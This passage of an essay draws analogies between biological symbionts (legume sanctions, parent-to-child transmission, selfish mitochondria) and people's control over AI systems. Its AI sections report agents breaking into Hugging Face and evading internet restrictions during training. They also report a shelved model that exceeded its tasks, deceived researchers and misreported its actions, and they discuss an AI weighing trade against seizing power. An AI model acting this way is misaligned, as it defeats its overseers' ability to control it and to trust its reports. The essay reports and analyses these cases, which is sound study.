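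GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The share was probably higher among people who could choose it, since only paying customers had the option. Businesses, universities and schools could keep it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts up to the end of March, found that the campaign had grown to cover how OpenAI changes and retires models in general. In May, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced further retirements, with 30 days' notice for one model and 90 for another. The campaign may have influenced these notice periods, but OpenAI does not give it as the reason.

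The protest constrained the developer, but it is a poor example of partner choice. No one has shown that enough users moved to a rival to force the decision. They complained, and the company gave way for a time because it wanted to keep them. Users' attachment also didn't depend on whether the model was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to emotion can lead its users to oppose its retirement. OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

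Attachment can therefore protect an AI system much as evolutionary addiction protects a symbiont, by making its removal painful whether or not it ever helped. OpenAI reported that the feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered a friendly style and controls for warmth. The model was removed, but its successors kept a trait that its defenders valued. If developers keep whatever users would miss most, they will sometimes preserve traits that help people and sometimes traits that only make them attached. Jedlička lists attachment among the social forces that could redirect the course of AI, but in this case it led people to defend an AI system against the company that made it.

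### Pauses and a shelved model

A developer can withdraw an AI model or decline to release it, much as a soybean starves an unproductive nodule. The developer can also retrain the model, which is more like a weevil's control over its bacteria because it changes the partner's behaviour directly.

In 2026 developers stopped work on some of their own AI systems because of how they had behaved. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Later in September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and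 any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, but that in internal tests it went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved in some respects but fell short in staying within its authority and in telling users what it had done. The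 company gave no new release date.

These decisions resemble sanctions in that bad behaviour led to a loss of resources or a withheld release. But OpenAI made them, not the model's users, and it judged its own product by its own standard, which it could later relax. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than withdrawing a model already in use would have been. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and the company had released two other GPT-6 models the week before. No hospital or bank had yet built its work around the shelved model.

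### What a sanction costs the one who imposes it

The more a company depends on an AI system, the more it loses by shutting the system off. If its AI agents' misbehaviour costs it less each month than a month without them would, the company does better to put up with them, and the developer has little reason to fear being cut off. The threat of a shutdown therefore weakens as the company reorganises around the system, even if the agents behave no better.

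A soybean avoids this problem because it has many nodules and can starve one while the others feed it. A company can likewise withhold business from one AI supplier if it uses several interchangeable ones, provided they don't all fail together. Italy could block ChatGPT in 2023 without much disruption partly because the service was so new. The same order would disrupt a country much more once its courts, clinics and tax offices relied on the service.

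The biologists' argument over punishment and thrift also applies to AI developers. OpenAI says it retires older models to concentrate on the ones most people use. That is thrift, and such withdrawals will continue without enforcement. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, meant giving up expected sales. A developer can keep making such sacrifices only while it can afford to, and a rival that doesn't make them may take its customers.

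Law can also make misconduct expensive for the developer, but a fine changes an AI system only if the people or companies fined respond by changing it. *How to Count AIs* addresses the earlier problem of identifying which AI agent caused a harm when agents can be copied. It proposes a legal entity, the A-corp, through which courts could hold someone responsible for an agent's actions. Penalties also require regulators willing to impose them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that as companies invest more in AI hardware and buildings, they have more to gain from influencing the officials who regulate them.

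### Could AI be made to need people?

If people are safer when institutions need them, they might try to preserve that need. AI developers still need people. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes how much AI output depends on human review, training and institutional competence that customers don't see. Developers have also relied on text that people wrote, and the paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they may use up most of the good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The timing depends on how training methods develop, but the estimate illustrates how a real need could lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

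Some proposals would keep people economically useful by building AI tools that make individuals more productive, rather than systems that do the whole job. Others would reserve certain decisions for people by law. A more radical idea is to bind AI systems to people through trade. The forum essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests giving AI agents legal rights, such as the rights to own themselves and make contracts, and cites *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. The reasoning is that a party that would lose something by ending a relationship has a reason not to attack. Suppose an AI system gains 10 a year by trading with people and could seize 50 once by force, ending the trade. It does better to keep trading if it expects the trade to last more than five years.

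The weakness is that people have to provide something worth the 10 a year. Economists point out that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the stronger side's time is limited. But a company can run more copies of an AI system when it needs them, so the system's time is less scarce than an expert's. Checking a person's work for mistakes may also cost more than the work is worth. If a developer could replace the human contribution for 20, the system would soon have no reason to keep trading.

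Kulveit and colleagues call legal limits on what AI systems may do "stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the more a company or country gains by evading it, so requiring a person in every decision creates an incentive to find a way around that person. Biological dependence is harder to undo. *Buchnera* cannot rebuild the genes it has lost, whereas engineers who design an AI system to need human approval know which part to remove. Yet cicadas have replaced *Hodgkinia* despite having depended on it.

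A need for people that is designed into AI systems could last if a government punished anyone who removed it. But the government would have to keep putting its citizens' interests ahead of the revenue and military strength that unrestricted AI might bring, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would do so once it no longer needed its citizens' work.

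## Does passing from parent to child make a symbiont kinder?

Biologists call the passing of a symbiont from parent to offspring vertical transmission, and its spread between unrelated hosts, either directly or through their surroundings, horizontal transmission. A soybean needs some defence against bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen, because their descendants can return to the soil and infect another plant. An aphid should need less protection from *Buchnera*, which reaches the next generation only inside the aphid's own young. A strain of *Buchnera* that left its aphids with fewer young would have fewer hosts.

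*Tracking Transmission of Apicomplexan Symbionts in Diverse Caribbean Corals* describes a drawback of each route for the symbiont. Vertical transmission guarantees a new host whenever the current one breeds, but a symbiont with no other route dies out if its host species does. A symbiont that spreads horizontally may never meet a suitable host.

The route of transmission matters to the host because it determines what the symbiont loses by doing harm. Biologists call this harm virulence, and they used to think that parasites became milder simply with time. Ebert and Bull (2008) report in *The evolution and expression of virulence* that the field has abandoned this idea. Almost any level of virulence can evolve, depending on what the parasite gains and loses by it.

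### How much harm pays

A small model shows how the balance shifts. Let x be the harm that a symbiont does, from 0 if its host has as many offspring as a healthy one to 1 if the host has none. The host then has a fraction 1 − x of the normal number. Suppose that harm also makes the symbiont more infectious, because it uses the host's resources to make more copies of itself, and that its infectious spread is √x. If v is the weight of vertical transmission in the symbiont's success, between 0 and 1, its fitness is

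v(1 − x) + (1 − v)√x

A little more harm reduces the first term at the rate v and increases the second at the rate (1 − v)/(2√x). The gain and the loss are equal, and fitness is highest, when the harm is

x* = [(1 − v)/(2v)]²

When the two routes have equal weight (v = 0.5), the favoured harm is 0.25. A harmless symbiont and one that sterilised its host would each have a fitness of 0.5, while one that took a quarter of the host's offspring would have a fitness of 0.625. The favoured harm falls to 0.11 when v is 0.6, and to 0.003 when v is 0.9. If v is a third or less, the symbiont does best by sterilising the host. Most of the improvement for the host therefore comes over a fairly narrow range of v, and a symbiont that still spreads horizontally now and then can become almost harmless.

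The square root in the model represents diminishing returns, since a symbiont has to do four times the harm to spread twice as much. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* found diminishing returns in a parasite that sterilises the water flea *Daphnia magna*. The parasite made more spores the longer an infection lasted, but the increase slowed. It made about 10,000 to 18,000 fewer spores for each extra offspring the flea produced.

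Other assumptions are more doubtful. In the model, a host keeps spreading the infection no matter how much the symbiont weakens it. *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite* describes the more usual assumption, that a more harmful parasite spreads faster but for a shorter time. If infectious spread were √x · (1 − x), a symbiont with no vertical transmission would do best with a harm of 1/3 instead of 1. The model also assumes that the symbiont alone determines the harm, but real hosts can clear an infection or evolve to tolerate it, and some parasites do damage with toxins unrelated to their growth.

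The model also assumes that one strain occupies each host, that sons and daughters pass it on equally well, and that v never changes. In the model, a symbiont can be harmless but not helpful. Under vertical transmission, a real symbiont would gain by increasing the number of its host's offspring, as long as the help did not reduce its own growth too much.

*Vertical and horizontal transmission of plant viruses* describes a model by the biologist Norio Yamamura in which both partners can change how much of the transmission is vertical. Below a threshold of vertical transmission, selection favours hosts that limit exploitation and parasites that increase it. If the host dominates, the relationship remains parasitic even though some transmission is vertical. If the parasite dominates, a mutation may push vertical transmission above the threshold, and the parasite then gains by doing less harm.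 In this model, a host that controls its parasite can therefore keep their interests from coinciding.

### Experiments that enforce a route

James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice tested the basic prediction in 1991 with *E. coli* and a filamentous (threadlike) virus, which makes an infected cell produce new viruses without killing it. The cell's daughters usually inherit the infection. The virus carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, so it could help the bacteria as well as burden them. When the researchers let it spread only by inheritance, it became less harmful and lost the ability to infect new cells.

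*Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016) describes how viruses passed from parent to daughter cells lost the ability to infect new cells. In some cases, the virus lost part of its DNA, and the cell kept copying the rest as a loop that made no new viruses. In others, the viral DNA became part of the bacterium's chromosome, much as mitochondrial genes have become part of the nucleus. Vertical transmission can therefore reinforce itself, because a virus that cannot infect new cells spreads only when its host divides.

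In *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999) let a virus spread only by inheritance, except at fixed intervals, when it had to infect new cells. Viruses that had longer periods of inheritance evolved to do less harm. They also produced fewer new viruses, as expected from the model's link between harm and infectiousness.

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, ran a similar test with an animal, the upside-down jellyfish, which gets food from algae that live in its tissues. They passed the algae only from parent to offspring in one treatment and spread them between unrelated jellyfish in the other. The algae spread between unrelated jellyfish multiplied faster inside their hosts and left them at a higher rate, while the jellyfish carrying them grew less and produced fewer young.

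Upside-down jellyfish normally pick up their algae from the sea, so the treatment that made the algae harmful used the more natural route. Something in the wild must usually limit the damage. Sachs and Wilcox found that algae that did more harm to their hosts also lost some fitness, which may be one such limit.

Some parasites use both routes, and the harm they do can depend on which one they take. *Host genotype and environment affect the trade-off between horizontal and vertical transmission* studied *Edhazardia aedis*, a parasite of mosquitoes. It spreads between larvae when an infected larva dies, but it can also pass vertically, into the eggs of a female that survives to adulthood. Well-fed larvae develop quickly and almost always allow the vertical route. According to the paper, selection should favour mosquitoes that make this route more likely, which would favour a less harmful parasite.

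### A virus that did not fit the prediction

Shapiro and colleagues tested the theory with M13, a filamentous virus. They grew infected *E. coli* in small wells and moved a sample of each culture into fresh medium every day for 20 days. In one treatment, they moved only the existing bacteria and viruses, so the virus persisted mainly by inheritance. In two others, they added uninfected bacteria of the original strain, which made up 1% or 50% of the new culture. In the last, they removed the old bacteria every day and mixed the viruses with fresh bacteria. Each treatment had 18 cultures.

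The original virus unexpectedly made the bacteria grow faster in these wells, so the experiment began with a mutualism. According to the usual theory, the benefit should have shrunk where the virus relied most on infecting new cells.

| Fresh bacteria added each day | Main route for the virus | Growth of evolved bacteria with their own virus, compared with the original infected bacteria | Effect of the evolved virus on the original bacteria |
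|---|---|---|---|
| None | Inheritance | No clear difference | Harmful in the few cultures tested |
| 1% | Mostly inheritance | Faster | Harmful |
| 50% | Both | No clear difference | Harmful |
| 100% | Infection | Not applicable, as the bacteria could not evolve | No clear change |

The virus that had to infect fresh bacteria every day did not become more harmful. The bacteria that received 1% fresh cells improved most, but the three treatments in which bacteria could evolve did not differ clearly from one another. This is only weak evidence that a mutualism evolves better with a little horizontal transmission than with none.

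In theory, a helpful virus that spreads only by inheritance can become common only as fast as its host's descendants outgrow their competitors. If the trait that makes the virus helpful also makes it more infectious, occasional infection spreads the trait faster. One of M13's proteins lets it enter cells and also makes their outer membranes leakier, so a single mutation could affect both spread and growth. Shapiro and colleagues had not shown that this happened.

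Shapiro and colleagues also had not expected viruses from the first three treatments to harm the original bacteria, which grew less densely with these viruses than with none. The evolved bacteria had apparently adapted to tolerate a virus that had become more harmful. Hosts that compensate for a harmful symbiont in this way can become addicted to it, as Jeon's amoebae did. But the researchers could not test whether their bacteria now needed the virus, because the drug most likely to remove it also removes a loop of DNA that the bacteria need to grow in the medium.

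The experiment therefore changed more than the route of transmission, because the bacteria had no chance to evolve with the virus where infection was the only route. In PeerJ's *Review History* for the paper, a reviewer suggested that differences in the size of the virus populations could also explain the results. Shapiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the virus changed most in the 1% treatment, where its population was probably smaller than in the treatment with only fresh bacteria.

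In a second experiment, reported in *Evolution of mutualism from parasitism in experimental virus populations* (2018), Shapiro and Turner infected the original bacteria again with six of the evolved virus populations. After 20 more transfers, nearly all the cultures had become mutualisms, and in the rest the virus neither helped nor harmed the bacteria. Many of the viruses now benefited both the bacteria they had evolved with and the original strain. But these viruses helped their own bacteria less than the viruses that harmed the original strain did. In the Yale Daily News article *Yale researchers show that mutualism can come from parasitism* (2018), Turner says that very little research has examined how species move between parasitism and mutualism.

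The 2018 experiment shows that a harmful relationship can become beneficial within weeks. But it did not compare routes of transmission, so it cannot show that vertical transmission caused the change. The best experimental evidence that vertical transmission reduces harm is still the earlier work on viruses and jellyfish.

### When inheritance is not enough

A symbiont gains from its host's reproduction only if it reliably gets into the offspring. The virus M13 began as a beneficial partner, but after 20 days Shapiro and colleagues could no longer find it in 15 of the 18 cultures that received no fresh bacteria. A newly infected cell makes 30 to 50 copies of the viral DNA, but its descendants each have only 5 to 15, and M13 seems to have no way to divide these evenly between daughter cells. If five copies went to two daughters at random, each daughter would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting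 none.

Shapiro and colleagues simulated this process without mutation or selection for resistance. Even a helpful virus could disappear when more than 90% of daughter cells kept it, because small losses added up and it had no new cells to infect. This may explain why the virus survived in the cultures that received fresh bacteria. It also means that a beneficial partnership can end by accident, without either partner evolving to cheat.

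The sex of the offspring matters too. The model's 1 − x counts all the host's young, but usually only mothers pass on *Wolbachia*, so sons don't help the bacterium spread. Suppose a female would have 10 daughters and 10 sons. If the bacterium kills the sons, and the food they would have eaten lets one more daughter survive, the mother has 11 offspring instead of 20, but the bacterium has 11 hosts that can pass it on instead of 10. Other strains spread by disrupting the matings of uninfected females. Mitochondria in most animals also pass only through mothers, so a similar conflict is possible.

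Competition inside a host can also undo the effect of inheritance. Suppose several strains share a host and spread only through its offspring, and each strain's share of the places in those offspring equals its share of the total growth. If one strain does harm y while the average is x̄, its fitness is proportional to (y/x̄)(1 − x̄). A strain that does more harm gets a larger share of the places, while all the strains share the loss of offspring.

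In this case, selection favours a harm level of 1 − R, where R is the relatedness of the symbionts in a host. A single strain (R = 1) should do no harm. With two equally common, unrelated strains, the favoured harm is 0.5, and with five it is 0.8. Frank made a quantitative prediction of this kind in *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence*, based on the relatedness of parasites that infect the same host. *Kin selection and virulence in the evolution of protocells and parasites* (1994) notes that parasites can arise even within groups that never exchange members, so sealing a host off from outside strains is not a complete solution.

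Mothers that pass on only a small sample of their bacteria reduce this competition, because the bacteria in each offspring are then likely to be close relatives. But small samples also allow harmful mutations to accumulate, as in *Buchnera*, and these can damage the symbionts over the long run.

New strains can still arise by mutation within one host's lifetime. *Experimental Evidence for the Evolution of Cheating in an Algal:Invertebrate Symbiosis*, a conference abstract by Wilcox, Sloan and Bissel, reports that algae from old jellyfish harmed new hosts more than algae from young jellyfish did, as expected if years of competition had favoured faster-growing strains. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but age might have affected the algae in other ways.

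### Partners that meet afresh each generation

Many lasting partnerships are not inherited. *Host–symbiont plasticity in the upside-down jellyfish Cassiopea xamachana* reports that upside-down jellyfish without algae remain polyps, the small stalked stage of their life. A well-fed polyp can keep budding off new polyps indefinitely, but it needs algae to become an adult jellyfish. Many different strains of algae will work, and each young polyp has to find its own.

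Legumes also acquire their rhizobia anew each generation. A bacterium that feeds a pea plant has no stake in the plant's seeds, but sanctions can partly replace the incentive that shared offspring would provide. Shared reproduction can strongly align two partners, but it is neither necessary, as these mutualisms show, nor sufficient, as *Wolbachia* shows.

Host sanctions and parent-to-child transmission fail under different conditions. Sanctions can lapse when the host no longer needs its partner's help, as may happen in legumes that get nitrogen from fertiliser. A symbiont that spreads only through its host's offspring spreads less when the host has fewer of them, whether or not the host can detect the harm. This protection lasts only as long as the symbiont has no other way to spread.

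## What conflict remains after two organisms have merged?

Animal mitochondria spread almost only through their hosts' eggs, so any that kill a host before it breeds die with it. After more than a billion years, mitochondria and their hosts mostly benefit from the same things, but some mitochondrial genes still multiply while making an animal or plant weak, sterile or dead. Biologists call it mitonuclear conflict when gene variants that spread through mitochondria work against variants that spread through the nucleus.

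Conflict persists because the two sets of genes still reproduce differently. A cell copies each chromosome in its nucleus once before it divides, and each of a parent's two copies of a nuclear gene has an even chance of reaching any one offspring. Mitochondrial DNA is far less regulated. A body cell has thousands of copies and a mature egg has more than 100,000, according to *Trans-generational maintenance of mitochondrial DNA integrity in oocytes during early folliculogenesis*. These copies replicate independently of the cell's division, and chance largely determines which daughter cell each one enters. They usually pass to offspring only through the mother, while nuclear genes come from both parents.

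### Copies that multiply at the cell's expense

The evolutionary biologist David Haig (2016) compares two mutations that might arise in one copy of the mitochondrial DNA. A mutation that made the copy 10% more efficient would barely help the cell, because thousands of other copies do the same work. A mutation that made it replicate 10% faster would become steadily more common in that line of cells, even if it harmed them. If the fast copy starts as one in 1,000 and leaves 1.1 copies for every one an ordinary copy leaves, it will make up half the total after about 73 rounds of copying, provided nothing opposes it.

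Baker's yeast is useful for studying this conflict because it can live without respiration, by fermenting sugar. Mutants that have lost some or all of their mitochondrial DNA form small colonies, so geneticists call them petites. *A positive role for yeast extrachromosomal rDNA circles?* explains that petites arise at a frequency of about 1% but are rare in nature because they grow more slowly than normal yeast when oxygen is available.

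Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke (2002), in *Conflicting levels of selection in the accumulation of mitochondrial defects*, built yeast strains whose cells contained both working mitochondrial DNA and DNA too damaged to support respiration. They grew these strains in populations of different effective sizes (roughly, the number of cells that leave descendants). The inability to respire evolved only in small populations. In a large population, cells that respire outgrow the others, which offsets the damaged DNA's advantage inside each cell. Chance has more influence on which cells leave descendants in a small population, so the damaged DNA's advantage inside the cell lets it spread. As a control, the researchers tracked mitochondrial mutations that gave resistance to an antibiotic. These showed no tendency to become more or less common in any culture, so the culture conditions alone don't explain the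 spread of the damaged DNA.

*Dissecting the sequential evolution of a selfish mitochondrial genome in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Dubie, Katju and Bergthorsson, 2024) describes a similar case in worms. A mitochondrial deletion rose to 90% of the copies of the mitochondrial genome within cells, even though it significantly reduced the worms' fitness. It arose in an experiment that kept populations very small to weaken selection among worms. In large populations of worms that all carried the deletion, its share slowly fell.

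Ma and O'Farrell (2016), in *Selfish drive can trump function when animal mitochondrial genomes compete*, studied direct competition between mitochondrial genomes in fruit flies. They injected fluid from one embryo into another to produce flies with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA, one of which carried a fault that, at 29 °C, disables an enzyme needed for respiration.

| Competing genomes | Temperature | Outcome |
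|---|---|---|
| Faulty genome and a closely related working one | 29 °C | The faulty genome declined |
| Faulty genome and a more distant working one from the same species | 25 °C and 29 °C | The faulty genome took over completely |
| Faulty genome and one from the species *Drosophila yakuba* | 29 °C | Both persisted, with the *yakuba* genome at about 4% for over 30 generations |
| Faulty genome and the *yakuba* genome | Cooler, so that the faulty enzyme works | The *yakuba* genome disappeared within two generations |
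| Ordinary genome and one from the species *Drosophila mauritiana* | 25 °C | The *mauritiana* genome took over completely |

The review *A battle for transmission* reports that when the faulty genome competed with the more distant working one, its share rose from about 20% to 90% within four generations. At 29 °C the flies did well as long as some of the working genome remained, then died when it ran out. Ma and O'Farrell followed five lines at this temperature, and one survived. In the survivor, the two genomes had exchanged DNA, producing one that combined the working gene for the enzyme with the stretch of the faulty genome where copying begins. This new genome also spread, so the faulty genome's advantage lay in the stretch that controls copying, which contains no genes for proteins. Ma and O'Farrell think that this stretch speeds up replication, though they did not show how.

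The *yakuba* genome lost for the same reason. After Ma and O'Farrell used an enzyme to destroy the rival DNA, flies with only *yakuba* mitochondria were as healthy as ordinary flies. But when the researchers put other genomes back in at 25 °C, even those that made flies much less healthy displaced the *yakuba* genome.

These contests were artificial, because the competing genomes came from maternal lines that would never normally meet in one fly. Ma and O'Farrell acknowledged that reports of selfish mitochondrial DNA in animals were extremely rare, but there are a few natural cases. *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast* cites starlings in Australia with two kinds of mitochondrial DNA, one of which has a moderate advantage inside cells but lowers the bird's fitness.

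### Plants that lose their pollen

Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen, and their mitochondria usually pass only into the seeds. Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100 on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation then stops it making pollen, and the plant puts the saved resources into 10 more seeds. Its mitochondria now reach 110 offspring instead of 100, so the mutation spreads. A gene in the nucleus passes to half the plant's offspring, whether through seeds or pollen, so it used to reach 100 and now reaches only 55.

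Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility because its cause lies in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. As sterile plants become common, pollen becomes scarce, and plants that still make it father more seeds. A nuclear gene that blocks the mitochondrial mutation's effect and restores pollen can then spread quickly. Such restorer genes have evolved in many plants.

A restorer can also hide the conflict, because if every plant in a population has one, they all make pollen and the sterility mutation goes unnoticed. Sterility can reappear a few generations after these plants cross with a population that lacks the restorer, when some descendants inherit the mutation but not the restorer. Plant breeders use both genes to make hybrid seed. Sterile plants cannot fertilise themselves, so all their seeds are fertilised by pollen from a second variety, and a restorer from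 that variety lets the farmer's crop make pollen.

Cytoplasmic male sterility is the clearest case of mitonuclear conflict because the mitochondria and the nucleus have evolved genes with opposite effects on the same trait.

### The neglect of males

A mitochondrial mutation can also harm males without benefiting females. Sons don't pass on their mitochondria, so a mutation that harms only sons can spread by chance as if it were harmless. Biologists call this "mother's curse". In a stronger version, the mutation also helps females, so selection favours it.

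In *Experimental evidence supports a sex-specific selective sieve in mitochondrial genome evolution*, Innocenti, Morrow and Dowling (2011) looked for traces of mother's curse in fruit flies. They combined five variants of mitochondrial DNA with the same nuclear genome and measured the activity of the nuclear genes. The variants made little difference in females but altered the activity of nearly 10% of the genes in males, many of them active mainly in the testes and other male reproductive organs. This fits mother's curse, but a change in gene activity is not necessarily harmful.

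Studies of individual mutations give more direct evidence. In *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility*, Patel, Miriyala and Littleton isolated a mitochondrial genome in which a single mutation lowers male flies' fertility. *Evolutionary genetics of the mitochondrial genome* (Dowling and Wolff, 2023), a review of the fly research, describes a second mutation that makes males but not females sterile when combined with some nuclear genomes. Other nuclear genomes partly or fully restore fertility in males with one or the other mutation, as restorer genes do in plants.

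Emmanuel Milot and colleagues tested the idea in people. *Mother's curse neutralizes natural selection against a human genetic disease* (2017) examines a mitochondrial mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, which destroys sight. According to Milot's account, *The mother's curse, from flies to humans*, the mutation reached Quebec with a Frenchwoman who sailed in 1669. Among carriers there, about eight men develop the disease for every woman. The researchers used family trees from Quebec's records, which cover more than five million people, to identify 2,038 carriers over 290 years.

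Male carriers had much lower fitness than female carriers or people without the mutation. If fathers had passed on mitochondria instead of mothers, the mutation's frequency should have fallen by 35.5% per generation, to about 1% of its original level after ten generations. With mothers passing them on, the analysis predicted a slight increase, though chance could explain it.

Most of the difference came from deaths in infancy, which doctors had not previously linked to this mutation, so the cause of these deaths is uncertain. All the carriers inherited their mitochondrial DNA from one woman, and another mutation in it could have contributed. The study is good evidence that selection can fail to remove a mutation that seriously harms males, but it covers only one mutation in one population.

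Biologists disagree about how common such mutations are. *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* reports that they are widespread in the fruit flies studied. *Temperature-Sensitive Reproduction and the Physiological and Evolutionary Potential for Mother's Curse* suggests that mitochondrial variants that affect only males may be the exception, and notes that researchers have identified them in only a handful of animals. It also reports only sparse evidence that mitochondrial diseases are generally worse in men.

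Some biologists have proposed mother's curse as a reason males often die younger than females. *Sex gap in aging and longevity* objects that females should then live longer in nearly every species that inherits mitochondria from the mother, but they don't. Animal mitochondria also have very few genes in which harmful mutations could accumulate.

The search for restorer genes on the Y chromosome has also been disappointing. Only males have a Y chromosome, so a gene on it could repair harm to males without affecting females. If such genes have evolved, males should do best when their Y chromosome and mitochondria come from the same population. Dowling and Wolff report that the combination affected flies' mating success, but not in the predicted direction, and that other studies found no effect on lifespan or activity.

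### What keeps the conflict in check

Inheritance from one parent stops a selfish genome from moving between families. Suppose both parents passed on mitochondria, and one variant of mitochondrial DNA always displaced the other in their children. While this variant was rare, nearly every carrier would have a partner without it, yet all their children would end up with it. If carriers had a fraction s fewer children than other people, the number of carriers would change by a factor of 2(1 − s) each generation, so the variant would spread as long as s was less than a half. When only mothers pass on mitochondria, the factor is 1 − s, so a variant that harms both sexes equally declines.

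Yeast illustrates the danger, because both parents contribute mitochondria. Some petite mutants copy their mitochondrial DNA so successfully that all the descendants of a cross with normal cells can inherit it. Yeast probably tolerates this because it mostly mates with close relatives, which usually have the same mitochondrial DNA.

It is less certain whether this danger explains why inheritance from one parent evolved. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* argues that earlier explanations fail under realistic assumptions, and proposes that mixed mitochondrial DNA is itself harmful. *The costs of being male* (Beekman, Dowling and Aanen, 2014) points out that inheritance from one parent limits fast-copying variants but creates the problem of male neglect.

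A bottleneck in copy number also helps. In mammals, the cells that develop into eggs go through a stage with far fewer copies of mitochondrial DNA than a mature egg has. Suppose 20% of a mother's copies are faulty. If each egg's mitochondrial DNA came from 100,000 of her copies taken at random, nearly every egg would be about 20% faulty, and the eggs would differ too little for selection to have much effect. If it came from only five, about a third of the eggs would have no faulty copies, and about 6% would have a majority of them. The worst eggs would then be more likely to fail, and their faulty copies would be lost with them. A small number of copies in each egg therefore strengthens selection against defects, whereas a small yeast population weakens it.

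Cells can also act against faulty mitochondria directly. In flies, a mitochondrion with damaged DNA loses some of the voltage across its inner membrane. This may keep out the proteins it needs to copy its DNA. The enzyme Pink1 may also respond to the drop by blocking protein production at the mitochondrion's surface. *Local mitochondrial physiology defined by mtDNA quality guides purifying selection* found that yeast, which has no Pink1, also selects against some damaged genomes within its cells. Fluorescent markers showed lower voltage and less of the cell's fuel, ATP, near the damaged DNA.

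Such checks depend on how well a mitochondrion works, so a faulty genome that copies itself quickly can still spread. The faulty genome that Ma and O'Farrell studied declined at 29 °C when it competed with a close relative, but took over when its working rival was a weaker competitor. The checks also don't protect the whole body for life. Taylor and colleagues note that defective mitochondria build up in people's body tissues and cause degenerative diseases.

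Most of the genes that mitochondria need are now in the nucleus, including those for the machinery that copies mitochondrial DNA. A nuclear gene gains nothing by making one mitochondrion replicate faster than another. Nuclear control is incomplete, though, because any DNA left in a mitochondrion must have a site where copying starts, and a mutation at that site can still give that DNA an advantage. The conflict ends only if mitochondria lose their DNA altogether, as they have in some parasites.

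### Conflicts of this kind between people and AI

Rainey asks whether a child should inherit the contents of an AI device from one parent or both. He cites mitochondria and suggests that transmission from a single parent "is likely to prove most potent", because inheritance from both could create harmful conflict. The calculation for mitochondria supports his suggestion. If software merged two parents' AI systems, a setting that always survived the merger could spread even if families with it had up to 50% fewer children. Copying the system from only one parent would prevent that spread.

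Rainey also asks whether sex should determine which parent passes on an AI system. If only mothers passed on their systems, those systems could come to serve sons badly, because their future would depend only on daughters. Software could avoid this by choosing one parent at random for each child. This would work only if the AI could not influence the choice, but Rainey expects that future devices may help determine how information passes on.

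A rule about parents would not control the other ways that AI spreads. Rainey doubts that what parents pass on could ever be free of outside influence, and worries that governments or religious groups might use it to steer behaviour. A developer can also send a new version to every user overnight. If it did so every month and always kept the version that people used most, there would be 300 rounds of selection in a human generation of 25 years. A feature that held people's attention but harmed their health or family life could spread through most of those rounds before any effect on the number of their children mattered. Similarly, a mitochondrial genome can copy faster than its rivals while weakening the fly that carries it.

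Companion apps could resemble the mitochondria that stop pollen production. An app that spreads through subscriptions gains from the time users spend on it, but not from their finding a partner and having children. Selection among apps could therefore favour those that take time away from human relationships, even if no developer intended it. Whether existing apps do this has to be tested empirically.

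Neglect is probably the most common conflict of this kind, and it can arise without inheritance. Employers choose the software that screens job applications. If a program wrongly rejects good applicants from one group, the employer may never find out, so it renews the licence and other companies buy the same program. Harm to the applicants doesn't affect whether the program spreads, just as harm to sons doesn't affect whether a mitochondrial mutation spreads, because sons don't pass on their mitochondria. Harm to sons therefore can't lead to a correction in the mitochondrial genome, but applicants can sue, regulators can demand tests, and the developer can look for the error.

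Some of the biological safeguards have rough counterparts in human-AI integration. An employer can withdraw AI tools that work badly, but if it copies popular tools every day and checks results once a year, a faulty one may spread throughout the organization before anyone notices. It would be safer to limit who can copy the tools. Cells have a similar limit, because the nucleus supplies the machinery that copies mitochondrial DNA. But for most AI systems, the developer controls the copying rather than the user or the AI.

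## Could a person and an AI system be inherited as one unit?

Every child inherits mitochondria through the egg, but no biological process passes on an AI system. Natural selection could act on people and their AI systems as pairs only if something else made the pairs differ from one another and produce new pairs that resemble them.

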